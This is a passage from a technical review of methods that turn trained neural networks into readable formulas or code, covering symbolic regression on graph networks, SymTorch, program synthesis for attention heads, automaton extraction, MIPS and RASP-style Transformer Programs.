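This is almost exactly $(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)(1 - 1/r)$, a mixture of the two force components. A reader expecting a separate formula for each direction might not recognise it at first.

The next table shows how closely the messages matched linear combinations of the true forces in two dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how many force laws symbolic regression recovered across the same four forces in two and three dimensions.

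| Messages | Charge | $1/r$ | $1/r^2$ | Spring | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no penalty | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 0.947 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 8 of 8 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 6 of 8 |
| Noise and penalty | 0.185 | 0.796 | 0.770 | 0.883 | 4 of 8 |

Prediction accuracy would not have revealed these differences. For the spring in two dimensions, the error was 0.047 without a penalty and 0.045 with the sparsity penalty, but only the network trained with the penalty had readable messages. The penalty also failed for electric charges. The bottleneck worked every time, but the user has to know how many components the force has.

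Cranmer and colleagues generated the usual list of formulas of increasing complexity and chose the one with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. For one $1/r$ force, the error fell from 2.48 at complexity 14 to 0.47 at complexity 16, and then only to 0.38 at complexity 22. They therefore chose the formula at complexity 16, $(4.59\,m_2 \Delta y - 15.5\,m_2 \Delta x)/r^2$, which has the correct form.

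They also trained networks that add up energies instead of forces. An energy is a single number, so it has no directions to mix. For charged particles, the distilled formula had the correct form for the potential energy, $0.0019\,q_1 q_2 / r$, apart from terms that do not affect the motion.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues already knew the laws in these tests. They then tried a problem without a known formula, using a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. The task was to predict each halo's overdensity $\delta$, which measures how much denser matter is there than on average, from the properties of the halo and its neighbours.

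With the sparsity penalty, only one of the 100 message components still varied noticeably. Symbolic regression on the message and node functions gave

$$\delta \approx a + \frac{S}{b + cM}, \qquad S = \sum_{j} \frac{d + M_j}{g + (h r_j)^{p}},$$

where $M$ is the halo's own mass, $M_j$ and $r_j$ are the mass and distance of neighbour $j$, and $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$, $g$, $h$ and $p$ are constants. Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants to the original data. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, which adds up the masses of all halos within a fixed distance, and 0.421 for always predicting the same value.

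The new formula is more like the old one than it looks. The fitted value of $p$ is about 20, so beyond a certain distance, doubling the distance divides a neighbour's contribution by more than a million, which is in effect a smooth version of the fixed cut-off. The new formula also has seven fitted constants and the old one has three, which may account for some of the improvement.

To test extrapolation, Cranmer and colleagues removed the halos with $\delta$ above 1, a fifth of the total, and repeated the whole procedure. They obtained a formula of the same form.

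| | Error on training halos | Error on removed halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on the halos it had trained on, so the formula leaves out part of what the network learned. Leaving that part out made the formula better at predicting the densest regions. The result comes from a single simulation, so it doesn't show how well the formula would describe real observations.

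### SymTorch

For several years, anyone who wanted to repeat this procedure on another network had to write much of the code themselves. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) introduced software that automates it for networks written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The user chooses a component and runs the network on sample data while the software records the component's inputs and outputs. PySR then searches for formulas for each output separately. The user can replace the component with a chosen formula and continue training the rest of the network, because gradients can pass through the formula.

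Tan and colleagues first repeated the particle experiments in two dimensions with a new way of shortening the messages, gradually removing the components that varied least until two were left. Symbolic regression then recovered the correct form for all eight components, two for each of four forces, though one formula contained a small extra constant and another included only one of the two directions. The bottleneck did equally well. They present the new method as a way to avoid specifying the number of components in advance, but they also describe the pruning as continuing until that number matches the system, and they do not explain how to decide when to stop if the system is unfamiliar.

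The formulas for the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ forces did not contain the mass of the particle receiving the message. Tan and colleagues explain that the message function can divide by this mass and output an acceleration, so the node function does not have to. The predictions are the same either way, but a user who interprets the message as a force would get the law wrong.

Their next experiment used physics-informed networks, which pay a penalty during training when their predictions violate a known differential equation. Each network had only ten data points, but after training it could supply 5,000 more for symbolic regression. Tan and colleagues obtained these formulas:

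| System | True solution | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | $e^{-1.974t}\sin(3.142x)$ | $e^{-1.981t}\sin(3.144x)$ |
| Wave | $\sin(3.142x)\cos(2.105t)$ | $\sin(3.147x)\cos(2.105t)$ |
| Damped oscillator | $1.005\,e^{-2t}\cos(19.90t - 0.100)$ | $e^{-2.000t}\cos(19.625t)$ |

The third formula omits a small shift in the wave, and its lower frequency partly compensates. In all three cases, the researchers gave the network the form of the governing equation, so symbolic regression found the solution to a known equation rather than a new law.

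The Lorenz system was a harder test. It consists of three equations,

$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \quad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \quad \dot{z} = xy - 2.7z,$$

and it is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow rapidly. Tan and colleagues hid the three variables by mixing them into ten measured quantities. They then trained a network to compress these ten numbers back to three, predict how the three change, and convert the result back to ten. The distilled equations traced out the Lorenz system's characteristic two-lobed shape after a suitable change of coordinates.

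However, the distilled equations must be approximations, because two of the three contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations multiply at most two variables together, and a linear change of coordinates cannot alter that. The distilled equations still predicted better than the network on 200 new trajectories, although the network was more accurate on the training trajectory. As with dark matter, replacing the network with a simpler formula seems to have removed details that didn't generalise.

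Tan and colleagues argue that distillation works best when the architecture forces each component to learn a distinct function. They contrast this with a 2025 study by Keyon Vafa and others, in which transformers predicted planetary orbits accurately. But symbolic regression on those predictions gave different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's law.

When a component is too complicated for a single formula, SymTorch can fit one that applies only near a chosen input. Tan and colleagues compared these local formulas with LIME, a standard tool that fits a linear approximation. The formulas were closer to the network's predictions than LIME's approximations on average across eight datasets, but not at every point tested.

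### Formulas inside a language model

Tan and colleagues also used SymTorch to replace feedforward blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers. These blocks have far too many inputs and outputs for symbolic regression, so they reduced the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most. They then fitted eight formulas for each block.

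They measured the effect on the model's predictions using perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing one block raised perplexity by 0.44, made the model 2.4 per cent faster and saved 158 megabytes of memory. Replacing four blocks raised perplexity by up to 3 points and made the model 9.8 per cent faster.

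To find the cause of this loss, Tan and colleagues compressed the inputs and outputs in the same way but left the original blocks in place. Perplexity rose by nearly the same amount in most cases, so most of the damage seems to come from the compression rather than the formulas. Skipping the blocks altogether was worse, so the formulas preserve something useful. But their variables are mixtures of many internal numbers with no known meaning, so a short formula saves computation but reveals little about what the block does.

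In another experiment, the researchers fitted formulas to the answers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion weights, on simple arithmetic problems. For the product of two three-digit numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$, the selected formula was

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3 \sin x_0}\right).$$

The correct formula, $x_0 x_1$, was also on the list, but the selection rule picked this one. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra term as a sign of systematic errors. It could also be an accidental fit to a few wrong answers, since nothing else suggests that the model computes a sine when it multiplies.

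### Python programs for attention heads

Attention heads may be easier to describe with programs than with formulas, because their behaviour often depends on words and grammar. An attention head gives each token in a text weights over the tokens it can draw information from. These weights form a matrix with one row per token, and each row adds up to 1. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to write Python functions that predict this matrix from the text alone.

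The language model received examples of an attention head's largest weights and wrote a function. For one head in GPT-2, an early language model, almost every token in an example sentence attended to itself, so a function that gives each token a weight of 1 on itself would be nearly right. Hayes and colleagues then showed the language model where its function had worked best and worst and let it revise the function once. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models for about $150.

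They scored each function by comparing every weight $\hat{w}$ it predicted with the real weight $w$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum \min(w, \hat{w})}{\sum \max(w, \hat{w})},$$

where both sums run over the whole matrix. The score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the matrices are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. For example, if the real weights in a row are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the function predicts 1, 0 and 0, the row scores $0.7/1.3 = 0.54$. The score is stricter than it may seem, because 70 per cent of the weight was in the right place.

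The best function for each head scored an average of 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama-3B. An appendix to the same paper gives lower averages of 61 per cent for GPT-2 and 67 per cent for TinyLlama. The scores for BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, were much lower.

Hayes and colleagues tested every function on every head, and the best function for 96 per cent of GPT-2's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's was one written for another head. The functions written for TinyLlama's own heads averaged only 28 per cent. Many of the best functions put most of the weight on the first token of the text. The language model therefore often failed to describe the head it was shown, but it produced general patterns that fit many heads.

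Hayes and colleagues also inserted the functions into the running models, because a function can score highly without preserving what matters to the model. They started with the best-fitting heads and replaced only the attention weights, so the information each head passes on still came from the original network. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average. When they used functions from the wrong category, such as one based on grammar for a head that attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent after they had replaced only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads.

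Switching heads off is a more demanding comparison, because a head that does little can be replaced with almost anything harmless. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with the functions preserved perplexity better than switching the same heads off at every replacement level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, which put their weight on the first token and contribute little to the output.

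The models also kept most of their accuracy on six question-answering tests when functions replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads. This is weaker evidence than the perplexity results, because GPT-2 did about equally well with up to half of its heads removed, and TinyLlama with up to a third. Each test also had only 200 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring functions are not particularly complex and that a substantial share of heads score below 60 per cent.

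## MIPS and the extraction of Python code from recurrent networks

MIPS, a method from 2024, derives Python code from the weights and internal states of a recurrent network. It builds on an older practice of describing such networks as finite state machines. MIPS uses no language model, whereas Hayes and colleagues had one write programs that imitate attention heads.

### Finite state machines in trained networks

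A finite state machine has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. For example, a machine that checks whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches it. The hidden state of a recurrent network is a list of numbers that can take a huge number of values, but if the network has learned this task well, its hidden states may still fall into two groups that correspond to "even" and "odd". Researchers can then build the machine's table by recording which group follows which for each input.

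Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, formed the groups with a grid, dividing the range of each hidden number into equal intervals and treating each box as one state. Their procedure starts in the box that contains the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol and notes the box where the network ends up. It then does the same from every new box. According to *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018), most earlier work grouped the hidden states in a similar way and then used a standard algorithm to reduce the machine to as few states as possible.

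It is difficult to choose the size of the boxes in advance. If they are too large, two hidden states that behave differently can share a box, and the machine treats them as one, but if they are too small, there are too many of them. Even with only two intervals per number, a network with 8 hidden numbers, the size Omlin and Giles used, has 256 boxes, and one with 50 has about $10^{15}$. Omlin and Giles also noted that their algorithm can extract different machines from the same network, so someone has to choose among them.

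Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided the fixed grid. They used L*, an algorithm from 1987 that constructs a finite state machine from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, which they answered by running the network on it. The second is whether a proposed machine is correct. Nobody can check this on infinitely many strings, so they compared the machine with a rough one obtained by dividing the network's hidden states into regions. When the two machines disagreed about a string, the researchers ran the network on it. If the proposed machine was wrong, they gave L* the string as a counterexample; otherwise, they divided the rough machine's regions more finely.

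This method recovered the correct machine in under two seconds for each of seven small languages that researchers often use as tests. On networks trained on somewhat larger languages, it found small, accurate machines within 30 seconds. The grid method did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and its incomplete machines often had more than 60,000 states. However, the proposed machine and the rough one can agree and still differ from the network, so the method doesn't guarantee a correct result.

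The method's counterexamples also revealed errors in networks that seemed perfect. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Their method found within seconds that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. But the method could not describe this network. After about three minutes, it proposed a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

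Finite state machines are also a clumsy way to describe counting. To check whether brackets are balanced, a program has to keep track of how many are open, and a finite state machine needs a separate state for each number. Each machine that L* produced for a network trained on brackets worked only up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. MIPS looks for formulas such as "depth + 1", which cover every depth.

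### The smallest network that works

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which stands for "mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis". Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks carry out their computations. The networks here have the form

$$\mathbf{h}_i = f(\mathbf{h}_{i-1}, \mathbf{x}_i), \qquad \mathbf{y}_i = g(\mathbf{h}_i),$$

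where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the $i$-th input, $\mathbf{h}_i$ the hidden state and $\mathbf{y}_i$ the output. Both $f$ and $g$ are small ordinary networks. MIPS has to find a formula for each of them.

MIPS begins by looking for the smallest network that can do the task, because a small network has less room for unnecessary computation. Five numbers determine the size: the number of hidden values, and the width and depth of $f$ and of $g$. The permitted ranges allow about 75 million combinations, which MIPS orders by size. For each combination it tries, MIPS trains five networks from different random starting points. If none of them gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 samples, it moves on to a larger size. Once a network succeeds, MIPS searches the sizes it skipped for the smallest one that works.

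The resulting sizes often make sense given the task. When the task was to output the number from five steps ago, the smallest network had six hidden values, enough to store the current number and the five before it. About a quarter of the tasks needed only one hidden value, and the largest network had 81.

### Rewriting the weights

Even the weights of the smallest network usually look random. When $f$ is linear, it has the form $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{V}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$, and any invertible matrix $\mathbf{A}$ turns the network into another one with the same outputs:

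$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{h}, \quad \mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{A}^{-1}, \quad \mathbf{V}' = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{V}, \quad \mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{b},$$

provided that $g$ reverses the change. The messages in the graph networks of Cranmer and colleagues were mixtures of the true forces for the same reason. Since training has no preference for a readable version, MIPS looks for one afterwards in five steps:

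1. Whitening rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in all directions. This only makes the next step numerically more stable.
2. A change to Jordan normal form makes $\mathbf{W}$ as close to diagonal as possible, so that each hidden value depends on few of the others.
3. The Toeplitz step simplifies $\mathbf{V}$ without disturbing $\mathbf{W}$. Ideally, each input then enters through a single hidden value.
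4. De-biasing removes the parts of $\mathbf{b}$ that have no effect on later hidden states and corrects $g$ accordingly.
5. Quantisation rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of an integer.

Jordan normal form is difficult to compute for trained weights because they are never exact. Consider the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ \delta & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\delta = 0$, the matrix is a simple memory, in which the first value becomes what the second was one step earlier, and it is already in Jordan normal form. But if training leaves $\delta$ at 0.0001, the exact normal form is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and −0.01, which does not look like a memory. MIPS uses a large tolerance of 0.7 so that it still finds the simple form.

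The Sum_Last5 task is to output the sum of the last five numbers. Michaud and colleagues extracted code for it with and without these five steps. In both programs, $x$ is the new input, and the output uses the updated variables.

| | Without the five steps | With the five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of a, b, c, d, e | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Next a | −b + c + 190 | x |
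| Next b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| Next c | b − e + 8 | b |
| Next d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| Next e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | −d + 483 | a + b + c + d + e |

Both programs are correct. If the input is a 7 followed by zeros, $d$ in the longer program equals 476 for five time steps and then returns to 483, so the program outputs 7 five times and then 0. This is hard to see from the code. In the shorter program, the variables hold the last five inputs. For some other tasks, MIPS succeeded only with the five steps.

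### From hidden states to bits and integers

The inputs in these tasks are bits or integers, but the hidden states are lists of real numbers. A network that reads lists of ten bits can pass through at most 2,046 hidden states after its first input, so it is technically a finite state machine. That description is useful only if most of those hidden states coincide or nearly coincide. MIPS looks for clusters that represent bits and grids that represent integers.

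With $b$ bits, the hidden states form $2^b$ clusters. The correspondence between clusters and bit combinations is unknown, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits give four clusters and 24 possible assignments, three bits give 40,320 assignments, and four bits give about 21 trillion. This may be one reason MIPS solved the task of computing the parity of the last three bits but not the last four.

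For integers, it looks for a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and a vector $\mathbf{b}$ such that every hidden state has the form

$$\mathbf{h}_i = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{k}_i + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{k}_i$ is a list of integers. Michaud and colleagues call this an integer autoencoder, because it compresses the hidden states into integers from which it can approximately reconstruct them. Suppose there is only one hidden value, and it takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. The values are therefore

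$$1.5 \times \{1, 2, 4, 5\} + 0.2.$$

The value for 3 would be 4.7, but the network never reached it on the training data. The method infers this value because it finds the spacing between clusters as well as the clusters themselves.

The starting point of the count is arbitrary, since 1.5 × {0, 1, 3, 4} + 1.7 describes the same values, and so is its direction. This explains why some extracted programs look odd. One program that sums a list starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result.

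MIPS finds the largest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. For 55 and 45, the remainders are 10, 5 and 0, so the answer is 5. In several dimensions, MIPS applies the same idea to areas or volumes. If pairs of vectors between hidden states span parallelograms with areas of 6, 9 and 15, one cell of the grid has an area of 3. When $f$ is linear, MIPS can skip this search and read the directions of the grid from the weights.

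Noise complicates the search. With gaps of 1.49 and 3.02 instead of 1.5 and 3, the first remainder is 0.04 instead of 0, and an algorithm that required an exact zero would continue and find a grid too fine to be useful. MIPS therefore stops when the remainder falls below a threshold. It tries thresholds between 0.001 and 1 and chooses the grid with the shortest description, where the length depends on both the size of the integers and the remaining errors.

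Michaud and colleagues found that networks tend to store $n$ integers along $n$ directions, but that these directions are usually not at right angles. They suggest this is because there are many more skewed arrangements than perpendicular ones, and a network can decode either kind easily. Bits were stored less regularly, in clusters that sometimes formed a parallelogram and sometimes had no obvious arrangement.

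### From lookup tables to Python

Once the hidden states are bits or integers, $f$ and $g$ are lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the simplest formula that reproduces each table. For bits, it can always list the combinations that give a 1 and join them with "or". If the result depends only on how many bits are 1, it also writes the function in terms of their sum and returns the shorter version. For example, adding two binary numbers produces a carry whenever at least two of three bits are 1. The list for this rule has four combinations, while the sum gives `b+c+d>1`.

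For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with coefficients rounded to integers. If that fails, it uses the brute-force solver from AI Feynman to search all formulas of up to six symbols, stopping at the first that matches the table at 100 data points. If none matches, MIPS still returns a program, but the program gives wrong answers.

Finally, MIPS puts the formulas into a Python template with a loop over the inputs. For binary addition, the resulting program has two variables, `a` and `b`, which both start at 0. It goes through ten positions, and at each one it reads a digit `c` of the first number and a digit `d` of the second. It then applies these rules:

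| | Rule |
|---|---|
| Next a | b XOR c XOR d |
| Next b | 1 if b + c + d is greater than 1, otherwise 0 |
| Output | the new value of a |

The new `a` is therefore 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The hidden states of this network had formed four clusters, which correspond to the four combinations of the output bit `a` and the carry bit `b`. The numbers come with the least significant digit first, so 3 is 1, 1, 0, … and 1 is 1, 0, 0, …. The program adds them like this:

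| Position | Carry in | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output 0, 0, 1, 0, … is 4. Children learn this method for decimal numbers, and engineers call a circuit that works this way a ripple-carry adder. The rule for `b` is the same at every position, so a reader can see that the method handles long carries. Price and colleagues had to test the Neural GPU to find out whether it handled them.

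Some extracted programs are less clear. For bitwise AND, where the output is 1 only if both input bits are 1, a programmer would write `c and d`. The program from MIPS has two state variables, and the rule for one lists six combinations of four bits. The program is correct but keeps some information about earlier inputs that never affects the output.

Other programs become clear only after a change of variables. In one task, the inputs are forces on an object and the outputs are its positions. At each step, a correct program adds the force to the velocity and the velocity to the position. The extracted program contains

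```
next_a = a-x
next_b = -a+b+82
y = -a+b-311
```

with $a = 82$ and $b = 393$ at the start. If $v = 82 - a$, the first line says that the force $x$ increases $v$, so $v$ is the velocity. The second line adds the previous velocity to $b$, and the output adds the current velocity to $b - 393$, which gives the position. The code contains the right law of motion, but a reader has to know what to look for.

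### Sixty-two tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers or bits into a new list. MIPS was counted as solving a task only if its Python program was 100 per cent accurate. It solved 32 tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, solved 30. Both solved 19 of the tasks, only MIPS solved 13, only GPT-4 Turbo solved 11, and neither solved the other 19.

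The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), records which part of MIPS was responsible for each task. Counting the successes by part gives:

| Type of formula needed | Tasks | MIPS | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in integers | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Non-linear in integers | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| Outside the scope of MIPS | 2 | 0 | 2 |

MIPS therefore did well mainly where a linear formula was enough. Many of those tasks are also very similar. Six involve summing the last two to seven numbers, and five involve recalling the number from one to five steps ago. Among the non-linear tasks, MIPS failed even to find the minimum and the maximum of the numbers seen so far, which GPT-4 Turbo did. It also failed on balanced brackets.

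The choice of tasks favours MIPS in another way. Michaud and colleagues wanted to test the extraction of algorithms, not the learning, so they discarded every task on which their networks did not reach perfect accuracy. The 32 successes are therefore a share of the tasks that such networks can learn. On a new task, the training could fail as well as the extraction.

GPT-4 Turbo had a harder problem in one respect, because it saw much less data than the networks. It received an input list and an output list with ten elements each, and had three attempts to write a program. The networks trained on batches of 4,096 for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, or at least 40 million samples, counting repeats. Ten elements may not be enough to identify a rule. In one task, the output is 1 for perfect squares and 0 for all other numbers, so a list with no perfect squares produces only zeros. Chance also seems to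 have played a part. GPT-4 Turbo solved the sums of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not the easier sums of the last two and three, and it solved addition in base 6 but not in base 2.

On the other hand, a language model is trained on a great deal of human code, probably including every algorithm in this benchmark. MIPS has no access to such code, and Michaud and colleagues argue that it could in principle discover algorithms that nobody knows, though the 62 tasks don't test this. They wanted to find out whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model failed. They write that the benchmark can never show that MIPS outperforms language models in general, because language models can write many kinds of programs that MIPS cannot.

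That result holds for a single model from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current ones. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reused many of the tasks to compare the Discrete Transformer with MIPS's published scores, but did not run a language model on those tasks.

### Why extraction fails

For each of the 30 unsolved tasks, a network had learned to give the right answers, so the failures occurred in turning the networks into code. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes.

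Noise can prevent the solver from finding the correct formula. In one task, the output is the absolute value of the current number minus the previous one. The hidden states nearly form a grid, but the network's non-linear units distort it, so a few entries in the lookup table contain the wrong integer. The solver accepts only formulas that match every data point it checks, so these few errors rule out the correct formula. People can look at the same table, recognise the pattern and ignore the errors. Michaud and colleagues suggest extracting the formula from a smaller range of numbers, where the distortion should be weaker. L* has the same weakness because it also treats every answer from the network as exact.

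The other cause is that a network may use quantities that are not integers, as happened in the tasks where the output is the most frequent number so far. A network could, for example, store the share of 1s. For the input 1, 0, 1, the stored values would be 1, 0.5 and 0.667. Over ten steps, such fractions fit only an extremely fine grid, which the integer autoencoder is unlikely to find. A programmer would use floating-point variables here, and Michaud and colleagues propose adding them to MIPS.

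The limit of six symbols may explain some other failures. The solver writes operators after their arguments, so the formula for a running total modulo 3, $(a + b) \bmod 3$, becomes $a\ b + 3\ \%$, which has five symbols. MIPS solved this task but failed to add two numbers in any base from 3 to 7. In base 3, addition requires the sum of two digits and a carry, modulo 3, which takes seven symbols. Formula length doesn't explain every failure, because MIPS also failed on running totals modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, whose formulas are as short as the one for 3. Those networks had between 2 and 67 hidden values, while the network for modulo 3 had one, so their hidden states were probably harder to decode.

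Michaud and colleagues say that many of the failures were near misses, and that better training and a better integer autoencoder would help. They tested MIPS only on tiny networks, and its searches can grow quickly, as the number of ways to assign clusters to bits shows.

### A proof for the adder

One advantage of an extracted program is that people can prove things about it. Michaud and colleagues did this for the binary adder, as an example of how extraction might contribute to provably safe AI systems. They used Dafny, a programming language with an automatic theorem prover. A programmer specifies what the code may assume and what it must return, and Dafny tries to prove that the code always meets that specification.

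They translated the Python program into Dafny by hand and added the condition that `b` is the correct carry from the previous position at the start of every pass through the loop. This means `b` is 1 if both previous digits were 1, or if exactly one was 1 and the previous output was 0, because that output means a carry had come in. Dafny checked that each pass preserves this condition and that the program's output always equals Dafny's own ten-bit addition.

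The proof covers all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, whereas a test batch of 65,536 can contain at most about 6 per cent of them. A computer could also have tried every pair within seconds. There are more than $10^{38}$ pairs of 64-bit numbers, too many to try, but the same argument about the carry would still apply. Both the proof and the Python loop fix the length at ten bits, although the paper claims that the proof covers any binary numbers. The program also drops the final carry, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0.

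The proof applies to the translated program, not to the network. The only evidence that the network does the same is that it made no mistakes on at least one test batch, and the email network with its "25.net" shows how weak such evidence can be. The proof by Cai and colleagues covered the network itself. With MIPS, a user can avoid the problem by running the extracted program instead of the network. The proof also required people to state what the correct answer was, which is easy for addition. For a previously unknown algorithm, they might be able to prove only simpler properties, such as that the output stays within a certain range.

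## The Discrete Transformer and transformers built to be read as programs

MIPS extracts code from small recurrent networks, but current language models are transformers. A transformer processes all positions of a text in parallel and keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each position. Attention heads and feedforward blocks add their results to this list. After a few layers, each number is a sum of many contributions, so symbolic regression rarely finds a short formula for it. Zhang and colleagues designed the Discrete Transformer, which they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, to keep these contributions separate.

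### Features that share directions

A network can store more features than it has numbers by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose it stores three features with strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ in two numbers, along directions 120 degrees apart. The first number is then

$$f_1 - 0.5f_2 - 0.5f_3.$$

The network can estimate a feature's strength by measuring how far the pair of numbers points in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three estimates are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, their estimates are only 0.5 each. The arrangement works best when few features are present at once.

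MIPS undoes some mixtures of features with an invertible matrix, so mixing alone does not rule out extraction. But no invertible matrix can recover three features from two numbers. Zhang and colleagues regard this entanglement as the main obstacle to extracting formulas from ordinary transformers.

### RASP and Tracr

Extracting a program from a transformer required a language for the computations that transformers perform. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted finite state machines from recurrent networks, introduced one called RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Each variable in RASP is a whole sequence. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as a feedforward block does. Attention corresponds to two instructions, "select" and "aggregate". For each position, "select" marks which positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages the values at those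 positions.

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) gives a RASP program for reversing a list. In the first layer, every position attends to the end marker and copies the marker's position number, which is 4 in the example below. A feedforward block subtracts the current position from this number to get a target position. In the second layer, each position copies the token at its target.

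| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | b | c | end |
| Target | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | end | c | b | a | start |

The program works for lists of any length and needs two layers with one attention head each. RASP was meant for this kind of analysis. A RASP program determines the minimum number of layers and the maximum number of heads a transformer needs to run it, and Weiss and her co-authors found that these figures helped predict what trained transformers needed.

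*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Because researchers know which program the transformer implements, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections for such tests, one with 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another with 86 programs and their compiled transformers. Compiled weights differ from trained ones, so the paper also converts compiled networks into transformers with a more realistic weight distribution.

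### Transformer Programs

Tracr cannot recover a program from a trained transformer. Friedman and colleagues therefore restricted a transformer so that training could produce only networks that can be converted to code. They call these networks Transformer Programs.

Each component writes its result to a separate part of the residual stream, so every result remains a separate variable. Training selects which variable each attention head uses as the query, which as the key and which it copies. The head also learns a rule that matches each query value to one key value. If several positions match, the head copies from the nearest, and if none do, it copies from the first token. Other heads count matches instead of copying. A feedforward block reads two variables and returns a category, so a table listing the output for every input pair describes it completely.

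In a simple test, the network receives alternating letters and numbers, such as b3c4a3c, and must output the number that followed the final letter the last time it appeared, which is 4 here. The trained program has two attention heads. The first stores at each position the token just before it, so the 4 is stored with a c. The second looks up a number stored with the current letter. Researchers call this combination an induction head.

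Training relaxes these choices with Gumbel-softmax sampling and lowers the temperature from 3 to 0.01. After training, software keeps the most probable option for each choice and prints the network as Python. The next table shows results for seven tasks on sequences of at most 16 tokens for brackets and eight for the rest. Accuracy is the share of individual output symbols that were correct. The last two columns give the program's length in lines before and after automatic shortening.

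| Task | Accuracy | Full length | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Count the tokens that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 |

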